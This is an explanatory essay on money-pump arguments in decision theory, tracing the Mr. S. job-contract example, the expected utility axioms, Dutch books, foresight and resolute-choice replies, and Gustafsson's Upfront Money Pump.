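# Money-pump arguments and the demand for coherent values

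## What is a money pump?

A money pump is a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they know all the offers in advance. The agent is whoever chooses, usually a person. Philosophers and economists who work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, use money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational whatever the preferences are about. The arguments also apply to ethics, because many moral views imply that some outcomes or acts are preferable to others, and those rankings have patterns too.

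The standard example dates from 1955. Mr. S. is looking for a job, and a department head can offer him three: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank means more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is enough to outweigh rank. Suppose he already holds contract A. The department head will exchange it for C for a $20 bribe, and Mr. S. pays. He then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the department head can offer the same trades again. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) introduced the case with bribes of $25. The $20 version comes from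 Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book that defends arguments of this kind in detail.

An agent who ranks A above B strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. Mr. S. has the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Preferences that form a loop like this are circular. They violate transitivity, the condition that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Because Mr. S. ranks A above B and B above C, transitivity requires him to rank A at least as high as C, but he ranks C above A.

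An agent can also lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. An agent who is indifferent ranks the options equally, so any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. For example, a person indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever comes with a penny. An agent with a preferential gap neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, and some small improvements to an option do not make the agent prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Sparing one block of one pyramid would probably not help them decide.

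The department head needs only one bribe, not three. Let A⁻ be contract A with a small fee attached. A⁻ is a soured version of A, meaning that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise unchanged. If Mr. S. prefers A to B, he presumably prefers it by some margin, so there should be a fee small enough that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. He swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻. At each step he gets something he prefers to what he had, yet he ends up with A⁻ when he could have kept A. Option A dominates A⁻, meaning that it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. This dominance gives the argument its force. Because A and A⁻ carry the same rank and salary, we can see that Mr. S. has done badly without settling how much rank is worth in dollars.

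The fee need not be money. It could be a headache or a wasted afternoon. As Gustafsson remarks, freely losing money is not irrational for someone who does not prefer having more of it. The argument depends more on the assumption about margins, which a person who cares only about things that come in indivisible units might not satisfy. Gustafsson addresses this by replacing the small fee with a small chance of a fee. The idea that the pump can run forever requires a stronger assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who pays ten cents a swap. For her to go on paying, the next swap must always be worth some further sum to her, however much she has already paid. That is doubtful for a collector down to her last dollar, but it only affects whether the dealer can ruin her, since one round of swaps already leaves her with the same stamp and less money.

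Losing money to a swindler is of course no proof of irrationality, since a swindler who knows more than his victim can fleece almost anyone. So Gustafsson defines the argument with some care. It has to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates some condition would, in some possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, while knowing from the start what sequence of choices they faced. "Some possible situation" means that no actual swindler need be anywhere about. (A Mr. S. who sees the whole sequence coming might refuse one of the trades, and Gustafsson answers with sequences designed to catch him anyway.)

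The preferences also have to stay the same throughout the trades. If Mr. S. changes his mind about A and C halfway through, his choices may come from successive rankings, each of them consistent. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over time, and a particular choice as evidence of it.

### The axioms of expected utility theory

Money-pump arguments are easiest to make against circular preferences, but their larger aim is to support expected utility theory, which is a theory about lotteries. A lottery here means any option that leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, so most real choices involve lotteries.

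Davidson and colleagues illustrate the need for such a theory with a congressman called Wright. His bill gives federal money to schools on condition that they do not discriminate by race. He thinks the full bill has a one in three chance of passing, while a version without the condition is practically certain to pass. He likes the full bill best, the weakened bill second and defeat least. To decide whether to compromise, he needs to know how far apart the three outcomes are in value, as well as their order. If the weakened bill lies exactly halfway between the other two, the outcomes can be given the values 2, 1 and 0. Holding out for the full bill is then worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3, and the compromise is worth 1, so he should compromise. He should hold out only if he values the step from the weakened bill to the full one more than twice as much as the step from defeat to the weakened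 bill.

It is fair to ask where numbers like these come from. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided that the preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms. In the form that Gustafsson uses there are four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other, so there are no preferential gaps.
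- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the agent ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every lesser difference.

Independence requires, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water, because the water is the same in both. Continuity excludes, for instance, an agent who would give up any sum of money to avoid even the smallest chance of being eaten by a tiger.

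The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then there is a way to give every outcome o a number u(o), its utility, such that the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Results of this type are called representation theorems because they show that numbers can represent a set of preferences. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, but choosing them fixes all the other utilities. Davidson and colleagues compare this to longitude, whose zero meridian could run through Palomar instead of Greenwich.

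Mr. S. has no such numbers, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Davidson and colleagues construct a case where the inconsistency is much harder to see. A person prefers W to X, X to Y and Y to Z. She is indifferent between X and an even chance of W or Y, between Y and an even chance of X or Z, and between X and a lottery with a 3/5 chance of W and otherwise Z. Any three of these four assumptions are compatible. But if W is assigned a value of 1 and Z a value of 0, the first two indifferences imply that X has a value of 2/3, while the third implies 3/5. Suppose she is now offered a lottery with a 5/8 chance of W and otherwise Z. She should prefer it to X because 5/8 is more than 3/5, but she should also prefer X to it because 5/8 is less than 2/3, so her preferences form a loop with only two members.

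No particular values follow from the theorem. A person who wants only to count blades of grass can satisfy all four axioms. Davidson and colleagues liken their project to Kant's because they too look for purely formal conditions on rational valuing, but they deny that any particular evaluation can be derived from such conditions. The utilities summarize preferences the agent already has; they are not amounts of pleasure that the agent is trying to collect.

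The theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms, so someone who violates them can accept the proof and keep violating them. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that reason, one axiom at a time. Gustafsson starts with completeness, because his argument for it uses none of the other axioms. His argument for transitivity then relies on completeness, the one for independence relies on both, and the one for continuity relies on all three. He considers the first three arguments compelling, but for continuity he finds only something that is almost a money pump. Because of this order, an objection to completeness also removes a premise from the other three arguments.

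### Ramsey's bets and the department head

The idea of testing a person's coherence by what they can be made to lose is older than the 1955 example. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have "a book" made against him. He meant a set of bets on which the person would lose whatever happened, which is now called a Dutch book.

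Davidson and colleagues adapted the idea to preferences, and thanked Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation for inspiring their example. Mr. S. starts with job C, pays $25 to move to job B and pays another $25 to move to job A. The story ends when the department head offers to sell him C, so it is not quite a money pump. Their first objection to Mr. S. is instead that he has no rational choice among the three jobs, since whichever he picks, there is another he prefers. Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether they meant to show that Mr. S. ends up paying for what he could have had for free. The psychologists Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the term "money pump" ten years later, in *Emerging technologies for making decisions* (1965).

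Dutch books are easily confused with money pumps because both end in a sure loss, but Dutch books test degrees of belief. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the example of believing that someone is over six feet tall more strongly than that they are over five feet tall. A person who is 70% confident of the first and 50% confident of the second, and who bets accordingly, will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the height is over six feet, and will sell for 50 cents a ticket that costs them $1 if it is over five. These trades leave them 20 cents down. If the height is over six feet, the two tickets cancel out, and if it is under five, neither pays, so they still lose the 20 cents. In between, they lose a further dollar. The fault is in this person's beliefs, since they may simply want more money, which is not odd. Mr. S. is right about every rank and every salary, so the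 fault, if there is one, is in his preferences.

A sure loss counts against a set of beliefs only if better beliefs would have avoided it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains a theorem about Dutch books, which says that no set of bets of the relevant kind guarantees a loss to someone whose betting odds obey the laws of probability. Gustafsson similarly claims that agents whose preferences conform to expected utility theory, and who use foresight, avoid exploitation even when the trade offers never end.

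### Three complaints

People who argue about values are quick to call each other inconsistent, and they can mean at least three things by it.

One is logical inconsistency, or contradiction. Someone who holds that all killing is wrong and that killing in self-defence is not wrong holds two claims that cannot both be true. (Whether they can shrug that off is a separate matter.)

Mr. S.'s preferences are incoherent, meaning that they fail a structural condition whose violation is not a logical contradiction. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and these three claims about him can all be true at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the meaning of "prefer" is usually taken to rule out strictly preferring both A to B and B to A. Transitivity is not usually taken to be part of that meaning, although Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the 1955 paper, later argued that it is,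 as it is for "longer than". If Davidson was wrong, logic alone cannot show that Mr. S.'s preferences are faulty, and the money pump is meant to supply the extra evidence. Mr. S. would contradict himself if he also believed that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, while believing that "better than" is transitive.

Writers use "incoherent" in different senses. The statistician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word for degrees of belief that are open to a Dutch book, and both he and Ramsey thought of this as a kind of inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it only for violations of the probability axioms and leaves open whether these amount to inconsistency. Leaving that question open seems safer for preferences as well.

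People can also be criticised for failing to treat like cases alike, but this fault does not by itself expose them to a money pump. Suppose a teacher accepts one late essay and rejects another only because she likes the first student. This may be unfair, but her preferences can still be transitive, in which case no dealer could extract money from her this way. Treating like cases alike does not guarantee protection either. Mr. S. applies one rule to all three pairs of jobs, taking the higher rank unless the difference in salary reaches $1,000, and this rule makes his preferences circular.

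### How a moral view comes to be tested

A money-pump argument can test a moral view if the view yields preferences, meaning that anyone who accepted the view and acted on it would choose one outcome or act over another. For example, the view that less suffering is always better yields preferences over outcomes, while the view that one should keep a promise even at some sacrifice yields preferences over acts. If a view has no implications for a pair of options, there is no preference to test, though there may be a preferential gap.

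Davidson and colleagues point out that formal conditions on preference have no direct bearing on whether a preference is a kind of belief or a kind of attitude, so people can use the money-pump test whether or not they think there are moral truths.

Gustafsson mentions a case in which a respectable principle produces circular preferences. A dedicated democrat prefers whatever the majority prefers. The citizens divide into three roughly equal groups. One group ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities of about two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The democrat therefore has circular preferences, even though every citizen's ranking is transitive.

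In such a case, the democrat need not pay the fee personally. Let A⁻ be policy A with some pointless paperwork added. Everyone dislikes the paperwork, but not enough to change how they rank the policy against B or C. Starting from A, the democrat accepts C, then B, then A⁻, with a majority in favour each time, and the country ends up with a policy that every citizen thinks is worse than A.

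## Can foresight or planning prevent the loss?

The department head's three trades work if Mr. S. judges each offer as though it were the only one he will get. But Mr. S. knows the whole sequence from the start, as a money pump requires. So he could look ahead and see where the trades lead, or choose a contract in advance and turn down everything else.

### Looking ahead

Mr. S. holds contract A. He can trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻, but the trading ends if he refuses any offer. He can decide what to do by backward induction, which means predicting his later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones.

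At the last offer he would hold B and could trade it for A⁻, which he prefers, so he would accept. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A⁻, while refusing means keeping C. He prefers C to A, and presumably also to A with a fee attached, so he would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between C and A. He prefers C, so he takes the first trade, stops there and pays nothing.

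Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard argument. But planning is not enough if Mr. S. fails to predict his own choices. Suppose he considers every possible result, chooses an acceptable one and starts towards it without asking whether he will later change course. No result is best, because for each one there is another that he prefers. A more lenient rule excludes a result only if he prefers some other result both to it and to everything he finds worse than it. This excludes A⁻, because he prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only result he finds worse than A⁻. The rule permits A, B and C, so he may aim for B and accept the first two trades. Once he has B, however, he can no longer get A. He can choose only between B and A⁻, and he pays because he prefers A⁻.

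In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz presented a sequence of offers that exploits even someone who predicts his own choices. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a version with a single fee. The department head makes three offers and repeats any that Mr. S. refuses. Mr. S. will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because every trade gives him something he prefers to what he holds.

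Suppose he accepted the first trade and now holds C. If he takes B, the last offer will be A⁻, which he will accept. If he refuses B, he will get the same offer again and end up with B. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he would take B and finish with A⁻. Suppose instead that he refused the first trade and still holds A. Taking C at the second offer would lead to B, and refusing it would lead to C. He prefers B to C, so he would take C and finish with B. His first choice is therefore between A⁻ and B. He prefers A⁻, so he makes all three trades and ends up paying for the contract he started with.

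The weak point is what Mr. S. predicts about himself after a mistake. By this reasoning it would be a mistake to refuse the first offer, and yet the reasoning relies on his choosing sensibly twice more after refusing it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think he might well doubt that, since someone who has just done something irrational has some reason to distrust himself. (Irrational acts might even become a habit.)

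Gustafsson shows how doubts about one's own future rationality can block the pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he takes the first trade, he will blunder later and end up with C, but if he refuses it, he will get B. He prefers B to C, so he ought to refuse. Taking the first trade would therefore be a mistake, and he expects to blunder only after making it. These expectations are consistent. Ruling them out would require assuming that a rational person must trust himself to be rational even after he has been irrational, which is hard to believe.

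### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with their Upfront Money Pump, which reverses the order of the offers so that accepting ends the trading and refusing continues it. Mr. S. again starts with A.

| Offer | If Mr. S. accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A⁻ for A | He ends up with A⁻ | He gets offer 2 |
| 2. B for A | He ends up with B | He gets offer 3 |
| 3. C for A | He ends up with C | He keeps A |

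Mr. S. accepts the first offer because he foresees that he would otherwise trade his professorship away. This looks absurd, since he is paying the department head just to go away, but it follows from his preferences. At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Foreseeing this, he would treat the second offer as a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A⁻ and B, and he prefers A⁻.

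Every choice that backward induction recommends in this sequence ends the trading, so we can reach the same conclusion without predicting anything about Mr. S. after a mistake. The two-step proof assumes only that he stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, as long as he has made no irrational choice so far.

First suppose that he could rationally refuse both A⁻ and B. He would then be rational at the third offer and take C, and he would know this at the second offer. Refusing B would therefore mean choosing C over B, which is irrational given his preferences. So he cannot rationally refuse both.

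Now suppose that he could rationally refuse A⁻. He would still be rational at the second offer, where, by the first step, he would have to take B. Since he knows this, refusing would mean giving up A⁻ for B, although he prefers A⁻. So he cannot rationally refuse the first offer either. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that he can rationally accept it, because accepting is plainly reasonable for someone who expects to end up with B otherwise.

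Rabinowicz had maintained in 2001 that no exploitation scheme against circular preferences could have this structure. The scheme can also be extended. For a longer loop, the department head first asks for the fee and then offers the other members one by one, in order. He can also go around the same loop many times. Suppose that Mr. S. keeps each of his preferences when the better option costs one cent more than the worse one, however much both cost. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, Mr. S. accepts that first offer. As with the stamp collector, the assumption is doubtful when he is close to ruin, but the argument does not depend on it.

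Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given what Mr. S. prefers. Mr. S. could not secure A at the first offer, because he could not make his later self refuse B and C, so A⁻ was the best he could secure. Gustafsson faults the preferences themselves, because only the loop in them prevents Mr. S. from keeping A for free.

Other philosophers have tried to build money pumps that don't rely on backward induction. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Tom Dougherty imagines a trader who holds one unit each of three goods, A, B and C. She can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a fee, a unit of B for one of A. She prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the others, so she need not predict anything, and she ends up with the goods she started with, minus the fee. This works only if the goods come in interchangeable units, her wish for another unit doesn't depend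 on how many she has, and her choices don't affect how rationally she chooses later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt the last condition. In John Cantwell's scheme (2002), whatever the agent does, she pays for something she could have had for free, but it may not be the thing she started with. She may come out ahead, and it is not clear that anyone has exploited her.

Arif Ahmed proposed a defence against the Upfront Money Pump in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017). On his rule, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation, Mr. S. should avoid, if he can, any option that may lead to a result he would not choose from the full list of results. He would never choose A⁻ from that list, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson's main answer is that the two-step proof still applies to Mr. S. and shows that refusing is irrational given his preferences. Ahmed replies that people who follow the rule still keep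 their money. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether their preferences are rational, which is an odd response from a defender of money-pump arguments. He also offers a scheme that takes money from people who follow Ahmed's rule.

In this scheme Mr. S. holds a lottery ticket that gives him an equal chance of each of the three jobs. Before the draw, the department head offers to leave him alone for a small fee. If Mr. S. refuses, the department head will wait for the draw and then offer him, for twice the fee, a job he prefers to the one he has won. There is always such a job, so he will accept as long as the fees are small. Either way he ends up with an equal chance of each job, but he pays double if he refuses the first offer and only the single fee if he accepts it. He would rather have the ticket for free than either of these results, so Ahmed's rule condemns both. It therefore forbids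 neither choice, and Mr. S. pays the single fee to avoid paying double.

### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump makes Mr. S. pay, but it takes further premises to show that his preferences are irrational. In plain words, Gustafsson's are these:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Only the options that are still open bear on what it is rational to choose.
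- If some preferences would force a person to be irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.
- A strict preference survives some small cost.

He also assumes that Mr. S. uses backward induction as long as he has made no mistake, and that the sequence of offers is possible.

Pettigrew, among others, makes the common complaint that a person may think it unlikely that they will ever meet a money pump. Gustafsson uses the premise about possible situations to set this complaint aside, since he thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of which situations they land in. If he is right, it does not matter how rare money pumps are or how little they cost. But then the argument does not show that circular preferences are harmful either, and Gustafsson says plainly that this is not its aim. Someone who thinks that irrational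 preferences must at least be likely to cause trouble will reject the premise. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows any irrationality at all, and say that the question would need another paper.

Most of the dispute about planning concerns the premise that only the options still open matter. Backward induction depends on this premise. When Mr. S. predicts that he would take C at the third offer, he assumes that he will decide only by whether he prefers C to A, and will give no weight to the offers he has already turned down or to any plan he made at the start.

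Frederic Schick argued in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) that an agent need not value each trade separately. Mr. S. may think that C is worth taking for A, B for C, and A⁻ for B, and still think that the three trades together are a waste of money. If he has already made the first two, he can therefore refuse the third. He generally prefers A⁻ to B, but not when he could have kept A. In the Upfront Money Pump, the same attitude would lead him to turn down the first offer. Gustafsson replies that this defence works only if it is rational to care whether he could have kept A, because if we could describe outcomes as finely as we liked, any choices would count as coherent.

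The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related complaint that if only open options matter, the agents in these arguments have no memory, which rules out the obvious strategy of looking at where the trades lead and committing to a plan. In a reply to a similar proposal about preferential gaps on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson denied that his argument depends on bad memory. He wrote that agents may remember that they could have had A, but once A is gone, the memory gives them no reason to reject A⁻. The disagreement is about what counts as a reason, and it is easiest to assess once someone has explained in detail how a commitment would work.

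### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen developed the idea of commitment at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calling it resolute choice. A resolute agent sticks to a plan even when they would choose differently without it. A resolute Mr. S. plans to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump, refuses them, and keeps A without paying.

McClennen thought of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", a passage Jaffray (1998) quotes in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*. Jaffray was looking for ways to help people who depart from expected utility theory in decisions that unfold over time. He observes that resolute choice requires giving up the principle that only open options matter, and he asks why the selves should cooperate. In game theory, players who move one after another and cannot make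 binding agreements are expected to reason by backward induction, and Mr. S.'s successive selves look like such players. Jaffray answers that the selves have some interests in common and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

Jaffray also works out how little the selves need to cooperate. Each self need only rule out choices that belong to no undominated plan. A plan is undominated if no other plan does better in every case. Such a plan never includes paying a fee to return to an earlier position, because refusing leaves the same opportunities open and saves the fee. Under this rule, Mr. S. refuses to pay for A⁻, since he could follow the plan that keeps A for free. But his selves have agreed to nothing further, so at the second offer he reasons backwards as before and takes B. The department head gets no fee, but Mr. S. ends up with a contract that he ranks below A⁻. To keep A,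 he must also turn down B and C, even though he prefers C to A.

Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of resolute choice and argues that none of them successfully defends circular preferences. In the simplest version, Mr. S. prefers C at the third offer, all things considered, but keeps A because that was the plan. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because, if Mr. S.'s preferences already take account of everything he cares about, he has no further reason to keep A.

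The philosopher David Gauthier suggested an instrumental reason for keeping to the plan. Mr. S. does better by following it than if he had never adopted it, because without it he would have paid for A⁻. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman, replies that this may be a good reason when Mr. S. adopts the plan, but it no longer applies by the third offer. At that point A⁻ is no longer an option. He can have A or C, and he prefers C.

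As Gustafsson reads him, McClennen holds that adopting a plan changes what one prefers. After Mr. S. decides to keep A, he no longer wants C, so he has no temptation to resist. Gustafsson concedes that this would save Mr. S.'s money. But he argues that if Mr. S. has to give up his circular preferences to escape the department head, the money-pump argument has succeeded even though the department head makes no money. This seems right as far as it goes, because a defender of circular preferences wants to show that one can keep them, and someone who drops them under pressure does not show that.

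Mr. S. might instead bind himself so that he cannot depart from his plan once he has made it. Gustafsson doubts that plans normally work like this, since people seem perfectly able to break them. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he sailed past the Sirens, but the rope gave him an additional option. If Mr. S. has such an option, the description of his situation should include it. The department head can then attach a high enough cost to make it unattractive, which leaves Mr. S. no better off than before. Gustafsson uses the same device against changing one's preferences. If preferences are irrational whenever they force irrationality in some possible situation, he needs only one possible situation where changing them is expensive. That would answer the objection that the device is too convenient because people often change their minds at no cost.

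In a milder form of resolute choice, an agent keeps to a plan unless they prefer to drop it. This matters when two options are incomparable, but it does not help Mr. S., because he prefers to drop his plan.

### Caring about the plan

In the version closest to Schick's reply, Mr. S. cares about sticking to his plans, or about not being a money pump. McClennen once described this as a second-order preference, a preference about how to act on one's other preferences. Gustafsson answers that anything Mr. S. cares about belongs in his overall ranking, so a second level is unnecessary. At the third offer, then, Mr. S. is choosing between keeping A as planned and taking C in breach of the plan. He prefers to keep A, so he can do so without acting against any preference or changing one halfway through.

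Gustafsson objects that it is not rational to care about these things for their own sake. Mr. S. made the plan because of what it would bring him. Once the first two offers have passed, the plan has no further use, and having adopted it gives him no reason to stick to it. Moreover, leaving the plan aside, he already preferred C to A when he made it, so even then he preferred that he take C if he ever had to choose between the two.

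Gustafsson appeals to sunk costs to argue against refusing a trade just to avoid being pumped. Sunk costs are costs that a person can no longer recover, and the usual advice is to ignore them. For example, having paid for a bad meal is no reason to finish it. In the standard sequence, by the time Mr. S. holds B and can have A⁻, he can no longer keep A for free. That he once could have should not affect his choice, just as the price of the meal should not affect the diner's. If he refuses A⁻ to avoid becoming a money pump, he keeps a contract he likes less and gets nothing for it. Gustafsson does not conclude that being pumped is rational. He holds that it is irrational to pay for something while one can still keep it for free, but that it need not be irrational once that option is gone.

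This is harder to apply to the Upfront Money Pump, where Mr. S. has lost nothing when the department head first asks for money. Gustafsson argues that Mr. S. is still going to lose A. If he refuses to pay, nobody can pump him at the second or third offer, so a dislike of being pumped does not affect his choices there. He would take C at the third offer, and therefore B at the second. Because he knows at the outset that he will not end up with A for free, he should treat it as already lost.

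But A is lost only if Mr. S. will take one of the later offers. If he cares about his plan and will keep to it, he can refuse all three and have A. The appeal to sunk costs succeeds against someone who merely dislikes being pumped, but to answer someone who cares about keeping to plans, Gustafsson has to claim that this concern is irrational. He acknowledges that this claim goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, which would not restrict what people may care about. Davidson and colleagues wanted purely formal conditions. If Gustafsson has to call some concerns irrational because of what they are about, the argument against Mr. S. does not rest on the structure of his preferences alone. There is some disagreement even about sunk costs, since Robert Nozick denied that one should always ignore them.

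In a 2023 essay on why people who believe in no independent moral truth might still do ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a conversation with someone who has circular preferences and is tired of hearing about money pumps. She says that if she sees a pump coming, she will pick whichever of the three options she would have chosen if she could have any of them, make a plan to get it, and stick to the plan. Carlsmith takes Gustafsson's main objection to be that it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against one's later preferences, and he does not accept this.

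He gives no argument for this in the dialogue, and the phrase "later preferences" is a little misleading, since the agent's preferences never change. Still, the agent can object that whatever she ends up with, she could have had something she prefers, so every possible outcome goes against one of her preferences. Gustafsson asks her to follow whichever preference applies to the last choice she faces. She asks why she should follow that one when doing so will cost her money. Gustafsson's answer is convincing if one thinks that a reason for acting must come from what one can still bring about. People who value reliability in themselves may disagree, and the money pump does not give them an independent reason to change their minds.

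### Offers that come as a surprise

A plan of this kind requires the agent to know which options she will have in future. Carlsmith therefore asks his imaginary opponent what she will do if she does not know. She replies that there is nothing wrong with trading in a circle if one learns something on the way. For example, she might pay to exchange a circus ticket for an opera ticket, learn that her favourite singer is ill, and pay to change back.

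Carlsmith answers that the cases are different because the opera-goer learns that the opera will be worse than she thought, while someone with circular preferences may pay to switch merely because she learns of another option. For example, she chooses chocolate over vanilla, hears that there is also strawberry, and pays to switch from chocolate to vanilla, even though the vanilla has not improved. His opponent makes a rough estimate of how much she is likely to lose through such surprises, finds that it is not much compared with what she would have to give up to make her preferences coherent, and keeps them as they are.

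She also has a less frivolous example. She would rather have a moderately happy child than no child, and she would rather have no child than pay for an expensive operation that would make the child very happy. But if she had a moderately happy child and the operation were available, she would be obliged to pay for it, and would prefer to. She believes no such operation exists, so she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it does exist, thinks it is too late to call off the pregnancy, and pays to sign up. Finally, she learns that she is not pregnant yet and pays to avoid becoming pregnant. She has paid three times to end up where she started, and it is not obvious that she was irrational at any point. Carlsmith suggests that the outcomes do not form a loop because they differ in whether she has neglected an obligation. She worries that he will redescribe every awkward case until his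 position has no content left.

Gustafsson does not need to win this exchange, because his definition of a money pump excludes losses that depend on surprise. In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), Rachael Briggs draws the line slightly differently, by whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects rather than whether he knows more than she does. On either view, surprise offers give people with circular preferences a practical reason to worry about losing money. The strength of that reason depends on how often such offers come, whereas the Upfront Money Pump only needs to be possible.

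### Offers without end

Some critics object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an exploiter could use an infinite series of offers against people whose preferences are perfectly coherent. Suppose someone prefers more money to less, and an exploiter keeps offering her another dollar, faster and faster, so that infinitely many offers fit into an hour. She can stop at any time by refusing an offer, and she keeps what she has. But if she accepts every offer, she must give all the money back and pay an extra dollar. It seems that she should accept each offer, since another dollar is better than none. Yet if she always does, she ends up a dollar poorer than if she had refused them all. Nobody thinks that preferring more money to less is irrational, so these critics conclude that being exploitable doesn't show that someone is irrational.

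Gustafsson replies that an agent who uses foresight is not required to accept every offer. If she were, she would predict at the first offer that she was going to accept all the later ones. Accepting would then lose her a dollar and refusing would lose her nothing, so she should refuse, which contradicts the supposition that she must accept. To show that she is not even permitted to accept every offer, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution. It is irrational to choose an option that could lead, without any further irrationality, to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) that someone who can neither bind herself to a plan nor influence her future choices must accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson answers that his proof does not assume she can do either.

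It is less clear what she should do instead. She should not always take the first chance to end the trading, because the exploiter could begin by asking for a small payment to go away, as in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse both to pay and to take the first dollar. Stopping at some enormous sum, such as a googolplex of dollars, would be arbitrary, and when she reached it she would have no reason not to go on for another googolplex. She could also roll dice each time, with a very small chance of stopping. She would then be certain to stop eventually, provided she could resist rolling again after a result that meant stopping.

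So a perfectly coherent person who is offered unlimited free money ends up with nothing. Gustafsson accepts this, which means he can't treat missing out on a certain gain as enough to show that someone's preferences are irrational. Whenever this person stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so her preferences would be irrational by that standard too. He therefore relies only on exploitation, where someone takes money from the agent and gives up nothing in return.

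A resolute person would do better here. She could decide to stop at a thousand dollars, do so, and go home with the money. On Gustafsson's view, she would have no reason to stop at that point, since the next dollar is as good as the last one. But this time the resolute person's preferences are not circular, and she leaves richer than a coherent person who follows his advice.

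## Can circular preferences be faulted without any trades?

Foresight and resolute choice help Mr. S. only when he faces a series of offers, because in a single choice he has no later self to predict and no plan to keep. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a fault that shows up in one choice. David Lewis took a similar view of Dutch books. In a passage that Levy (2014) quotes in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Lewis remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and said the real trouble was holding two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction.

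### One choice among three jobs

In 2013 Gustafsson turned the first objection that Davidson and colleagues had raised against Mr. S. into a short argument. The department head offers Mr. S. all three contracts at once, and he has to take one, but whichever he takes, he will prefer another. If it is irrational to choose an option while preferring another that is available, he cannot choose rationally. Gustafsson argued that anyone who accepts the trading argument should accept this one too, in which case it would not matter whether Mr. S. can foresee the trades.

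The premise that it is irrational to choose an option when you prefer another available one is easier to reject than the premise that it is irrational to pay for nothing. If someone with circular preferences is offered every option in the loop, they will prefer another option to whichever one they choose. Calling every such choice irrational therefore comes close to assuming that circular preferences are irrational.

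Levy objects to a different step, Gustafsson's assumption that Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of jobs also settle what he prefers when he can have any of the three. Forcing him to choose ensures that he takes a job, but not that he would then prefer another. In an example Levy borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured. When offered all three, he can happily go to Rome.

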